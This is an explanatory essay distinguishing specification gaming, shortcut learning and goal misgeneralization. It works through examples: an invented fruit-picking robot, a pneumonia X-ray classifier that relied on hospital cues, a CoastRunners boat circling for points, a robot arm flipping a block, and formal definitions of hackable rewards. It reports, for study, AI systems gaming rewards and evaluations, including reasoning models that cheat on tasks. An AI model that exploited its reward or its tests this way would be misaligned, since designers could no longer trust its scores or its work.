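# Telling specification gaming, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization apart

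## Three failures and how they are defined

Specification gaming, shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization are three ways a machine-learning system can do well on its training measure and still fail to do what its designers wanted. In specification gaming, the measure itself rewards the wrong thing. In shortcut learning, the system relies on a cue that only happened to accompany the right answer. In goal misgeneralization, it learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. People often confuse the three, partly because the system does well in training in every case. The confusion matters in practice because rewriting a reward function doesn't help a system whose reward function was already correct.

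### Training, and what it leaves open

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step so that the outputs score better on some measure. In supervised learning, the measure is how well the outputs match labels, the right answers that designers attach to examples, such as "ripe" or "unripe" for a photograph.

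In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions in an environment without being given a list of right answers. A reward function gives the results a numerical score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Large language models usually go through both kinds of training, first on huge amounts of text and then by reinforcement on skills such as mathematics and coding.

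Designers tell a system what they want mainly through rewards, labels and human ratings. The general term for all of this is the specification.

After training, the system receives inputs it has never seen. If these come from the same source as the training data, a system that did well in training usually does well on them too. If they differ systematically, as when a delivery robot trained in summer has to work in snow, the change is called a distribution shift. How the system handles the shift depends on which rule it learned, and the training data rarely determine which rule that is.

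In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would solve this task perfectly, one using shape, one using the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and one using position. All three give the same answers on new pictures made the same way, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing once the experimenters broke the link between position and category. The design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, would have ruled out this shortcut. So networks with different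 architectures can learn different rules from the same data. Inductive bias is whatever in the model and the training method favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

### Where the names come from

Victoria Krakovna's 2018 list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, collects cases of AI systems finding loopholes in their objectives. She called the term "a somewhat vague category" and reserved it for clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, gave the usual definition: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their lead example, a simulated robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead. They blame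 the task description rather than the learning algorithm.

The loophole can be in the environment rather than the reward formula. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward signal from a reasonable reward in an environment that has a bug or lacks some constraint. The first requires changing the reward, and the second requires fixing the environment. They concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and environment define the task together.

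Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, and they classify decision rules by which tests each one passes. They use "shortcut learning" as a single name for a phenomenon that already had many. Machine-learning researchers knew parts of it as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, and psychologists who study animals call it unintended cue learning. In one example from animal psychology, rats used the smell of the paint to find their way through a maze, though they had seemed to rely on fine differences in colour despite their poor colour vision.

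"Goal misgeneralization" is the newest of the three terms. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An early version of their work used the phrase "objective robustness failure", but they later switched to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed, partly to avoid confusion with faulty rewards. Shah and colleagues also used the term in their own paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

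Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent meets a distribution shift and keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. If the agent stops doing anything sensible, that is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization the more dangerous of the two, since a competent agent can steer its way into arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent one causes accidents. "Goal" here means that the agent acts as if it were maximizing some other reward, whether or not it has inner wishes.

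### One formal picture

Shah and colleagues describe training in terms that cover both supervised and reinforcement learning. Each setting θ of the parameters gives a function f from inputs to outputs, whether those are images and labels or observations and actions. A scoring function s(f, D_train) measures how well f does on the training data D_train, and training searches for a setting with a high score. Now take two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, with functions f₁ and f₂, such that

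s(f₁, D_train) ≈ s(f₂, D_train), and both scores are high,

while f₁ and f₂ give different outputs on inputs that training did not cover. The score has no way to choose between them. Inductive bias decides, together with accidents such as the random numbers the parameters started from. If f₁ is what the designers had in mind and training lands on f₂, nobody will notice until the inputs change. This is the structure behind goal misgeneralization, and behind the star-and-moon network too.

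Specification gaming needs a different line. There the fault lies in s, which ranks some unwanted function above the intended one:

s(f_bad, D_train) > s(f_intended, D_train).

This failure does not require a distribution shift. A more thorough search makes it worse because it is more likely to find f_bad. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a correct specification matters more as algorithms improve.

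Shah and colleagues connect this to a scheme by Ortega and colleagues, also at DeepMind, who distinguish three objectives. The ideal specification ("wishes") is what the designers want, including everything they didn't write down. The design specification ("blueprint") is what they used to build the system, such as the reward function. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes the system's actual behaviour. In specification gaming, the blueprint differs from the wishes, and the behaviour follows the blueprint. In goal misgeneralization, the blueprint agrees with the wishes, but the behaviour departs from both. In shortcut learning, the behaviour departs from the blueprint in the same way, but the system is trained on labels instead of rewards.

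Feedback is misspecified when it rewards the wrong thing, and underspecified when it is correct for the cases it covers but fits several different rules or goals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its account of misalignment on this distinction: an incorrect specification leads to specification gaming, an underspecified one can lead to goal misgeneralization, and a single system can have both problems.

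### A fruit-picking robot

An invented task shows the difference. A grower wants a robot that picks ripe apples and puts them in a crate.

Suppose first that the grower places a scale under the crate and gives the robot one point whenever the reading rises by the weight of an apple. During training, the robot learns to lift an apple out of the crate and drop it back in, which earns a point each time and takes far less effort than reaching into a tree. By evening it has ten thousand points but only one apple in the crate. This is specification gaming. The failure appears in the training orchard, and further training only makes the robot faster at it.

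Shortcut learning can occur if the robot uses a separate vision network to sort the apples on the tree into ripe and unripe. Suppose every label in the training set is correct, but the photographer shot the ripe apples on sunny September evenings and the unripe ones on grey July mornings, and the network learned to classify apples by the light. It correctly classifies test photographs from the same sessions. But on an overcast picking day, it classifies ripe apples as unripe, and the robot leaves them hanging.

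For goal misgeneralization, let the vision work and let the reward be right: one point for each ripe apple in the crate, with a person checking, and no points for anything else. In all the training orchards the crate stands at the end of the row. The robot learns to pick ripe apples and take them to the end of the row. Then it moves to an orchard where the crate stands halfway along. It picks carefully, steers around the crate, and sets the apples down on bare ground at the end. By the grower's own reward function it earns nothing. (Had it driven into a ditch instead, that would be a capability failure.)

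In the notation above, "take apples to the crate" is f₁ and "take apples to the end of the row" is f₂, and both get the same training score. The apple-dropping robot is f_bad, which scores higher than a robot that picks apples as intended.

A small change to the story makes it harder to classify. Suppose all the ripe apples in training were red, and in the new orchard the robot fills its crate with red plastic tags. One engineer will say that the vision network misclassified the tags, and another that the robot is competently collecting red things. Both have a point, and the literature allows both descriptions. Shah and colleagues write in an appendix that shortcuts in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues also see the similarity, but they think it is hard to separate skills from goals in supervised learning. They argue that this is easier in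 reinforcement learning, because skill roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal to the reward function.

### Three diagnostic questions

For a real case the definitions come down to three questions. The table gives the answers one would expect in a clean example.

| | Specification gaming | Shortcut learning | Goal misgeneralization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the training feedback reward the bad behaviour? | Yes | No | No |
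| Did the training data separate the intended rule from the learned one? | Often, but the feedback favoured the wrong one | No, or too rarely | No, or too rarely |
| Is the failure a wrong prediction or competent pursuit of something else? | Usually competent pursuit of a high score | Wrong prediction | Competent pursuit of another goal |

At least where the reward function is available, scoring the bad behaviour with it is a fairly direct test for the first question. Langosco and colleagues point out that the unintended behaviour scores high when the reward is misspecified, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained with.

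The second question is what more data could do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing levels" for training situations in which the true goal and its stand-in call for different behavior, such as an orchard with the crate halfway along the row. Its method assumes that designers can train in such situations once they have found them, and that the reward is reliable there. The second assumption is easy to overlook, but the paper warns that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these rare situations. If the grower moves the crate in some of the training orchards but the person checking looks only at the end of the row, fixing an underspecified reward has produced a misspecified one.

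The third question is the least clear-cut, as the red tags show. It works best for systems that carry out long sequences of actions, because their behaviour can reveal what they are skilled at separately from what they are aiming for. A classifier that outputs one label provides little behaviour to inspect, so "wrong prediction" is usually the simpler description.

### Unsettled usage

Researchers do not use these terms consistently, and "reward hacking" varies the most. Dharna and colleagues treat it as another name for specification gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some people limit it to exploiting rewards during reinforcement learning, while others apply it to exploiting any evaluation, even after training is over. The wider sense includes task gaming, which is cheating on a task as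 the prompt states it, whatever in training caused the cheating. A model can do this even if training never rewarded that particular cheat, so classifying a behavior as reward hacking in the wider sense does not answer the first diagnostic question.

"Specification" can also be used broadly. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. Taken literally, that would make most goal misgeneralization a specification fault, since somebody decided to put the crate at the end of every row. The two categories are distinct only if "specification" refers mainly to the feedback.

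Shortcut learning has no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which identifies three in use. A shortcut may be a feature that gives high accuracy only on data like the training data, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, or a feature that small adversarial changes can break. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the term beyond classifiers, to a reinforcement-learning agent with two tools, web search and a Python interpreter. In training, the factual questions that called for search came with a particular pair of formatting tags, and the mathematics questions that called for Python did not. When the experimenters added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent used web search. To measure such reliance, the paper groups examples by correct answer and cue, then subtracts the average error from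 the error in the worst group, since a low average can hide a high error in one group.

Papers even associate the term "underspecified" with different failures. DeepMind's 2025 paper links it to goal misgeneralization, whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls underspecification a frequent cause of goal *misspecification*. The latter paper also suggests that reward tampering, where a system interferes with the reward signal itself, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Krakovna and colleagues had discussed tampering as one of the challenges in solving specification gaming.

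Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) merge the terms most broadly, in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University. They list goal misgeneralization, specification gaming and reward tampering among the "synonymous or closely related concepts" to reward hacking, and they use "shortcut learning" for a language model's habit of padding its answers because length earns reward. This makes some sense for chatbots, whose reward is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what people want. But their own formalism does not support treating these terms as synonyms. They define a "proxy gap", the true objective minus the reward used in training, and say that reward hacking happens when training exploits this gap. For the robot that carries its apples past the crate, the gap is zero everywhere because its reward was exactly what the grower wanted, yet the robot still failed.

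## The X-ray classifier that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia

The standard real-world example of shortcut learning comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues asked whether a network that detects pneumonia at one hospital also detects it at another. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of scans were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

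They trained one convolutional network on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both, then tested each on patients who were not in its training data. They trained no pneumonia network on the Indiana scans. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

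| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other training hospital than at its own. Neither showed a clear drop in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia scans, so those scores are very uncertain.

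In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' halves of that set. The pooled test adds comparisons that neither half contains, such as a sick Mount Sinai patient against a healthy NIH patient, and a model can get that comparison right by identifying the hospital alone. Over nine in ten of the pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the scans without pneumonia came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues also built a trivial model that scored 0.861 by ignoring the image and ranking every scan by its hospital's pneumonia rate.

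The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai scans. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

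The heatmaps showing the token came from the network trained to name hospitals, so the evidence about the pneumonia classifier is indirect. People retelling this result often confuse the two networks. Geirhos and colleagues say the pneumonia classifier itself learned to detect the token, as do Bell and Wang (2026) in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*.

The best of that evidence comes from a further experiment, in which Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients. Every group drew half its patients from each hospital and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 and 0.641. Reversing the imbalance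 gave 0.849 and 0.683. The jump on the training hospitals is strong evidence that the network used the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. The fall in Indiana is less certain because the error ranges overlap.

"Hospitals instead of pneumonia" slightly overstates the problem, because the network trained on both hospitals could still rank patients within Mount Sinai by pneumonia risk far better than chance. Some of that ability may come from finer shortcuts, such as recognising the department where a scan was taken. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency scans from its ward scans with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

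### The arithmetic of a shortcut

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans. Pneumonia is present in 800 scans from the first hospital and 50 from the second. A classifier that labels every scan from the first hospital as pneumonia and every scan from the second as pneumonia-free would be right about 800 scans from the first and 950 from the second. It would be 87.5% accurate without using any information about the lungs.

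If a third hospital used the same scanners as the first, but only 10% of its patients had pneumonia, the rule would classify every patient there as sick and be right 10% of the time. With the second hospital's scanners, the rule would classify every patient as healthy and be right 90% of the time, while missing every case of pneumonia.

A rule that reads the lungs and correctly classifies 85% of both sick and healthy patients at any hospital is far more useful than the shortcut, but its training accuracy is lower, at 85% compared with 87.5%. A mixed rule, which reads the lungs at the first hospital and calls everyone at the second healthy, has higher training accuracy than either. It classifies 850 patients correctly at the first hospital and 950 at the second, or 90% overall, but misses all 50 sick patients at the second.

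This complicates the formal picture of two functions with roughly equal training scores, because here the shortcut scores higher than reading the lungs. That looks like the inequality for specification gaming, but the hospital cue helps only because of the mix of patients in the sample. Every label is correct, and each healthy patient the shortcut classifies as sick counts against it. If the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the advantage would disappear even with the same labels, whereas the apple-dropping robot would keep earning points in any orchard.

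### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four nested sets, which the stars-and-moons network illustrates.

The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "say star if there is a white pixel", which fails because the moons have white pixels too. The next set contains the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these only memorise those pictures and fail on new ones, which is overfitting. The third set contains the rules that also work on new pictures made the same way, including rules based on position, number of white pixels or shape. The innermost set contains the intended solution, here shape, which keeps working when the pictures change in ways that don't affect the right answer.

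A shortcut is a rule in the third set but not the fourth. Different changes expose different shortcuts. For example, varying the size of the objects makes pixel counting fail, but the position rule still works.

Overfitting can't explain the X-ray results, because Zech and colleagues reported scores only on patients held out from training. Their pooled test corresponds to the third set, and they used the Indiana data to try to test for the fourth.

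A distribution shift reveals a shortcut that the model had already learned. The star-and-moon network was using position before anyone moved a star. Likewise, the invented hospital rule ignores the lungs of every patient in the training hospitals, and checking whether it can tell patients apart within the first hospital would show this without a third. Geirhos and colleagues describe such failures as generalisation in an unintended direction. For example, some networks label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high confidence, so they have generalised from their training pictures, but not in the way a person would.

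Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the drain. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, the network might pass tests at many of them but fail when it moves from treated patients to emergency patients who have not been treated yet.

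*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines shortcuts in a way that does not depend on a model failing a test. Designers decide which features are relevant to the task, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on a correlation with any other feature. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world, like the one between drains and collapsed lungs, from those that come from how people collected the data. The correlation between hospital and pneumonia in the invented example is of the second kind, because somebody chose those two hospitals, which have different pneumonia rates.

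Bell and Wang reviewed the machine-learning literature and found four common complaints about spurious correlations: the cue has nothing to do with the task, it fails on new data, a person wouldn't use it, or using it causes harm. They use the pneumonia study to show that a cue can be open to some of these complaints but not others. The third complaint is weaker here than it looks, because a good doctor does consider how common pneumonia is among a clinic's patients. The mistake is to apply one hospital's rate to another hospital's patients.

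### Why training favours shortcuts

One reason, as the arithmetic shows, is that the shortcut can be the better predictor on the training data. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to use a spurious feature when the relevant features are noisier. This fits the X-ray case well. Zech and colleagues shrank every scan to 224 by 224 pixels, as was usual, and note that this removes valuable detail about the lungs. Signs of the hospital still remained almost everywhere in the image.

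That explanation is incomplete, because position and shape were equally reliable in the stars-and-moons pictures, and the network still relied on position. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to how easy each feature is to learn, which depends on the architecture, the data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the method for adjusting the parameters. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, penalises a network for giving the right label a low probability. Once position alone produces confident correct answers, the penalty is close to zero, so there is little pressure to learn about shape. The usual adjustment methods also tend to produce simple functions.

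Very large networks can also keep a shortcut by applying it to most of the data and memorising the exceptions. In the invented example, a network could learn "first hospital means pneumonia" and memorise the 200 healthy patients there. It would then have perfect training accuracy at that hospital without learning anything useful about lungs.

Ease of learning does not fully explain why models take shortcuts. The survey cites work in which models took the shortcut even though it was no easier to learn than the intended rule. More data does not solve the problem by itself either. With a million more scans from the same two hospitals, at the same pneumonia rates, the hospital cue would be just as useful for predicting pneumonia. Some training methods target spurious correlations directly, with mixed results.

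### Does the classifier have a goal?

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues include the pneumonia study among the image-classification shortcuts that can be seen as goal misgeneralization. They give the intended goal as "detect pneumonia", the misgeneralized goal as "detect hospital", and the capability as detecting features in images.

Their definition allows this reading because it refers only to behaviour and capability. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the new situation, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one.

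The invented rule meets the behavioural part of the definition because, at the third hospital, it sorts scans by scanner flawlessly but diagnoses pneumonia terribly. Whether the network is capable of the intended task depends on what else it has learned. If it computes only the scanner type, it would have to learn about lungs from scratch, and the failure would be a capability failure under this definition.

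The real classifier fits goal misgeneralization less well. A network that only detected hospitals would give every Mount Sinai patient the same score, but this one ranked them with an AUC of 0.805. In Indiana, "detect hospital" doesn't determine what the network should output, because it wasn't trained on images from there. For their main examples, Shah and colleagues also want some non-trivial task on which the system is nearly optimal. The network that named hospitals would meet that standard, but that was the task its designers trained it to do.

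The goal reading has some value because it puts classifiers and agents in one framework and directs attention to what a network does well, not just to its mistakes. Someone who suspects a hospital shortcut can score the network's outputs against both the scanner and the diagnosis to see which they match better.

It loses the reason for singling out goal misgeneralization, which is the danger of an agent that competently keeps working towards the wrong goal. A classifier outputs a number and stops. If someone covered the metal token, the network could still identify the hospital from other cues it learned in training. This resembles persistence, but the network would not have found a new method in response to losing the old one.

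Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from the animal psychologist Lloyd Morgan, proposing that we shouldn't credit a machine with a high-level ability when shortcut learning explains the result. They mean abilities such as object recognition, but the same caution seems right for goals. We can predict the classifier's behaviour just as well by saying that it relies on the hospital as by saying that it wants to detect the hospital. For a lone classifier, shortcut learning is therefore the better description.

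### Shortcuts in current models

Later medical models train on far more images but still carry hospital signatures. Pathology foundation models are large networks that learn from microscope images of tissue, and other researchers then adapt them to particular diagnoses. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types from five medical centres. A simple classifier using the internal representations of one model, Phikon-v2, could identify the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

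They also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, the patches that a model represents most similarly. Their robustness index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, so an index below 1 means the centre has more influence. Only one of the ten models scored above 1, at 1.2.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that being able to identify the hospital from a model's representation does not show that the model uses this information in its diagnoses. Likewise, the fact that one of Zech's networks could identify the hospital does not show that the other relied on the hospital to diagnose pneumonia. In an example from the review, a researcher removed most of the hospital information from a model called UNI. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC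 for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of UNI's success at diagnosis evidently did not depend on the hospital signal.

There is also more direct evidence that models rely on the centre. When models in de Jong and colleagues' study got the cancer type wrong, the similar images that misled them came disproportionately from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such images did, against 20% expected by chance. Kömen and colleagues ran a larger evaluation, covering 20 models and 34 centres. The review reports that errors in controlled tests increased as the centre became a more useful cue to the label. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), models with more training data tended to be more robust in the same evaluation, but none was fully robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also found no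 uniformly robust model, though models whose representations followed biology more closely lost less accuracy to shortcuts.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) revisited the chest drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, by attaching small classifiers to its internal layers. The AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.840 on scans with drains and 0.812 on scans without, a much smaller gap than an earlier network's 0.940 and 0.770. In the later layers, healthy patients with drains still got more confident predictions than healthy patients without them, which is consistent with a drain shortcut. This result is suggestive at best, because the drain labels for healthy patients were unreliable. Of five images that the researchers inspected by eye, three had a drain despite a "no drain" label.

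For models that answer questions about images, the shortcut can be in the question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models released in 2025 kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. They then trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. Like the trivial model that scored 0.861, it had no access to the scans, yet on held-out questions it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

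A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text. The images clearly helped OpenAI's GPT-5, which got 66.3% right with them and 37.7% without them, where guessing would give 20%. Without images, its accuracy fell to 32% when the researchers shuffled the answer options, and to 20% when they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Its text-only advantage over guessing apparently came from familiar combinations of questions and options.

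Language models can form similar links between grammar and subject matter. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained OLMo-2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each subject area its own sentence patterns. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the pattern it had learned for them, but 40% in a pattern from another subject area. The pattern should have mattered much less if the model had simply memorised that Paris goes with France. Replacing key words with their opposites barely reduced accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same. The smallest model showed a similar drop between patterns, so size did not help here. Evidence from models that the researchers had not specially trained is more mixed. On one sentiment task, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85% to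 48% when the pattern changed, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 33%.

### The three questions applied

*Did the training feedback reward the bad behaviour?* For the pneumonia classifier, it mostly did not. A wrong diagnosis counted against the network at every hospital, even though the mix of patients made the hospital a useful cue. However, Zech and colleagues labelled Mount Sinai's scans with software that counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources. To that extent, the hospital predicted the label even among equally sick patients, and the feedback was misspecified too. The study can't separate the effect of the looser standard from that of real differences in how sick the patients were.

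*Did the training data separate the intended rule from the learned one?* They ruled out the crudest shortcut, "Mount Sinai means pneumonia", because they included 27,881 Mount Sinai scans without pneumonia and 1,353 NIH scans with it. This may be why the network also learned something about lungs. But the data gave no evidence against a rule that combines the lungs with the hospital's pneumonia rate, because such a rule is more accurate at those two hospitals. Equalising the two hospitals' rates removed that advantage.

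The failure is a wrong prediction, not competent pursuit of something else. The classifier overestimates or underestimates the probability of pneumonia, partly because of where the scan was taken, and it takes no further action that could show it pursuing anything.

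## The racing boat that scored points without finishing the race

The best-known example of specification gaming is a boat in a video game. In 2016, OpenAI was training reinforcement-learning agents on CoastRunners, a race that people play to finish quickly and, ideally, ahead of the other boats. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly by making progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the team assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

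The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

In retelling the story, Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward that designers give along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score. The warning about shaping applies either way, because rewarding a step towards a goal can change which behaviour earns the most reward. One safeguard, potential-based shaping, assigns a value to every position, then adds reward when the agent moves to a higher value and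 subtracts it when the agent moves to a lower one. A boat that circles back to where it started therefore gains essentially nothing. The CoastRunners targets gave points on every pass, and the game took none away when the boat turned back.

### The block that the robot flipped

The designers of the Lego robot did add shaping rewards. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm never learned the task from ordinary starting positions, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So they tried rewarding the stages, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack.

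The 0.25 was a reward for grasping, because the researchers reasoned that a brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But in one version they calculated this reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face, so flipping the brick was enough to earn it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick, though it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

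Popov and colleagues ran into another problem, where the arm didn't stack the brick because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The task could be learned, since their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how a small reward for an intermediate step can cause this kind of failure. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in a waiting state. From there it can move to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point, and then to a valuable goal, after which it goes back to waiting. If the goal is worth 1,000 points and each wait lasts 100 steps on average, going for the goal earns about 10 points per step. But if the designers mistakenly give 50 points for being on the stepping stone, an agent that stays there earns 50 points per step. Training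 therefore favours staying, even though the true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

An agent gets stuck at an intermediate step toward its goal when it can't reach the goal often and can stay at that step. CoastRunners is similar because a boat finishes a race only once, but the targets keep reappearing.

### Better training and more tracks

Suppose racing earns 100 points a minute and circling in the lagoon earns 120. A crude training method may never discover the lagoon, so its boat learns to race and looks well behaved. A better method tries more routes and finds the lagoon, and its boat learns to stay there and circle. Training for ten times as long won't bring the boat back to the course, because circling still earns more points.

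Training on more varied tracks doesn't help either. If all ten training tracks have a lagoon, the boat learns to look for targets that reappear quickly and stay near them. If only six have one, the best policy is to circle on those six and race on the other four, which earns an average of 112 points a minute, compared with 100 for always racing.

The apple-picking robot that walked past its crate differs from the boat because moving the crate in some training orchards would have corrected the robot's behavior. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same distinction more generally, arguing that training on a wider range of tasks removes many accidental correlations between a goal and the reward, but reinforces the wrong goal if the reward is consistently wrong across tasks.

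Changing the reward helps. If a lap takes two minutes and the designers add 100 points for each completed lap, racing earns 150 points a minute, more than the 120 from circling. OpenAI suggested training on many similar games to infer a "common sense" reward function in which finishing the race counts. This would replace the original reward, whereas training on more tracks would leave it unchanged.

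### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. Given an environment and a set of policies, the two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

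J₁ is the proxy, the reward used in training, and J₂ is the true reward, which captures what the designers want. If π is racing and π′ is circling, circling scores higher on the proxy (120 versus 100), while racing scores higher on a true reward of one point per finished race. One such pair is enough to make the proxy hackable.

Leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make it hackable. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy reward leaves out the kitchen, it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one, though it treats some unequal plans as equal. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, which is worth more to the owner.

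Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function defines a direction in which behaviour improves. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies alone. With a finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight cleaning plans, useful unhackable proxies do exist, apart from degenerate cases.

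Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, and that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue that policy. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards and observed hacking in five of nine settings.

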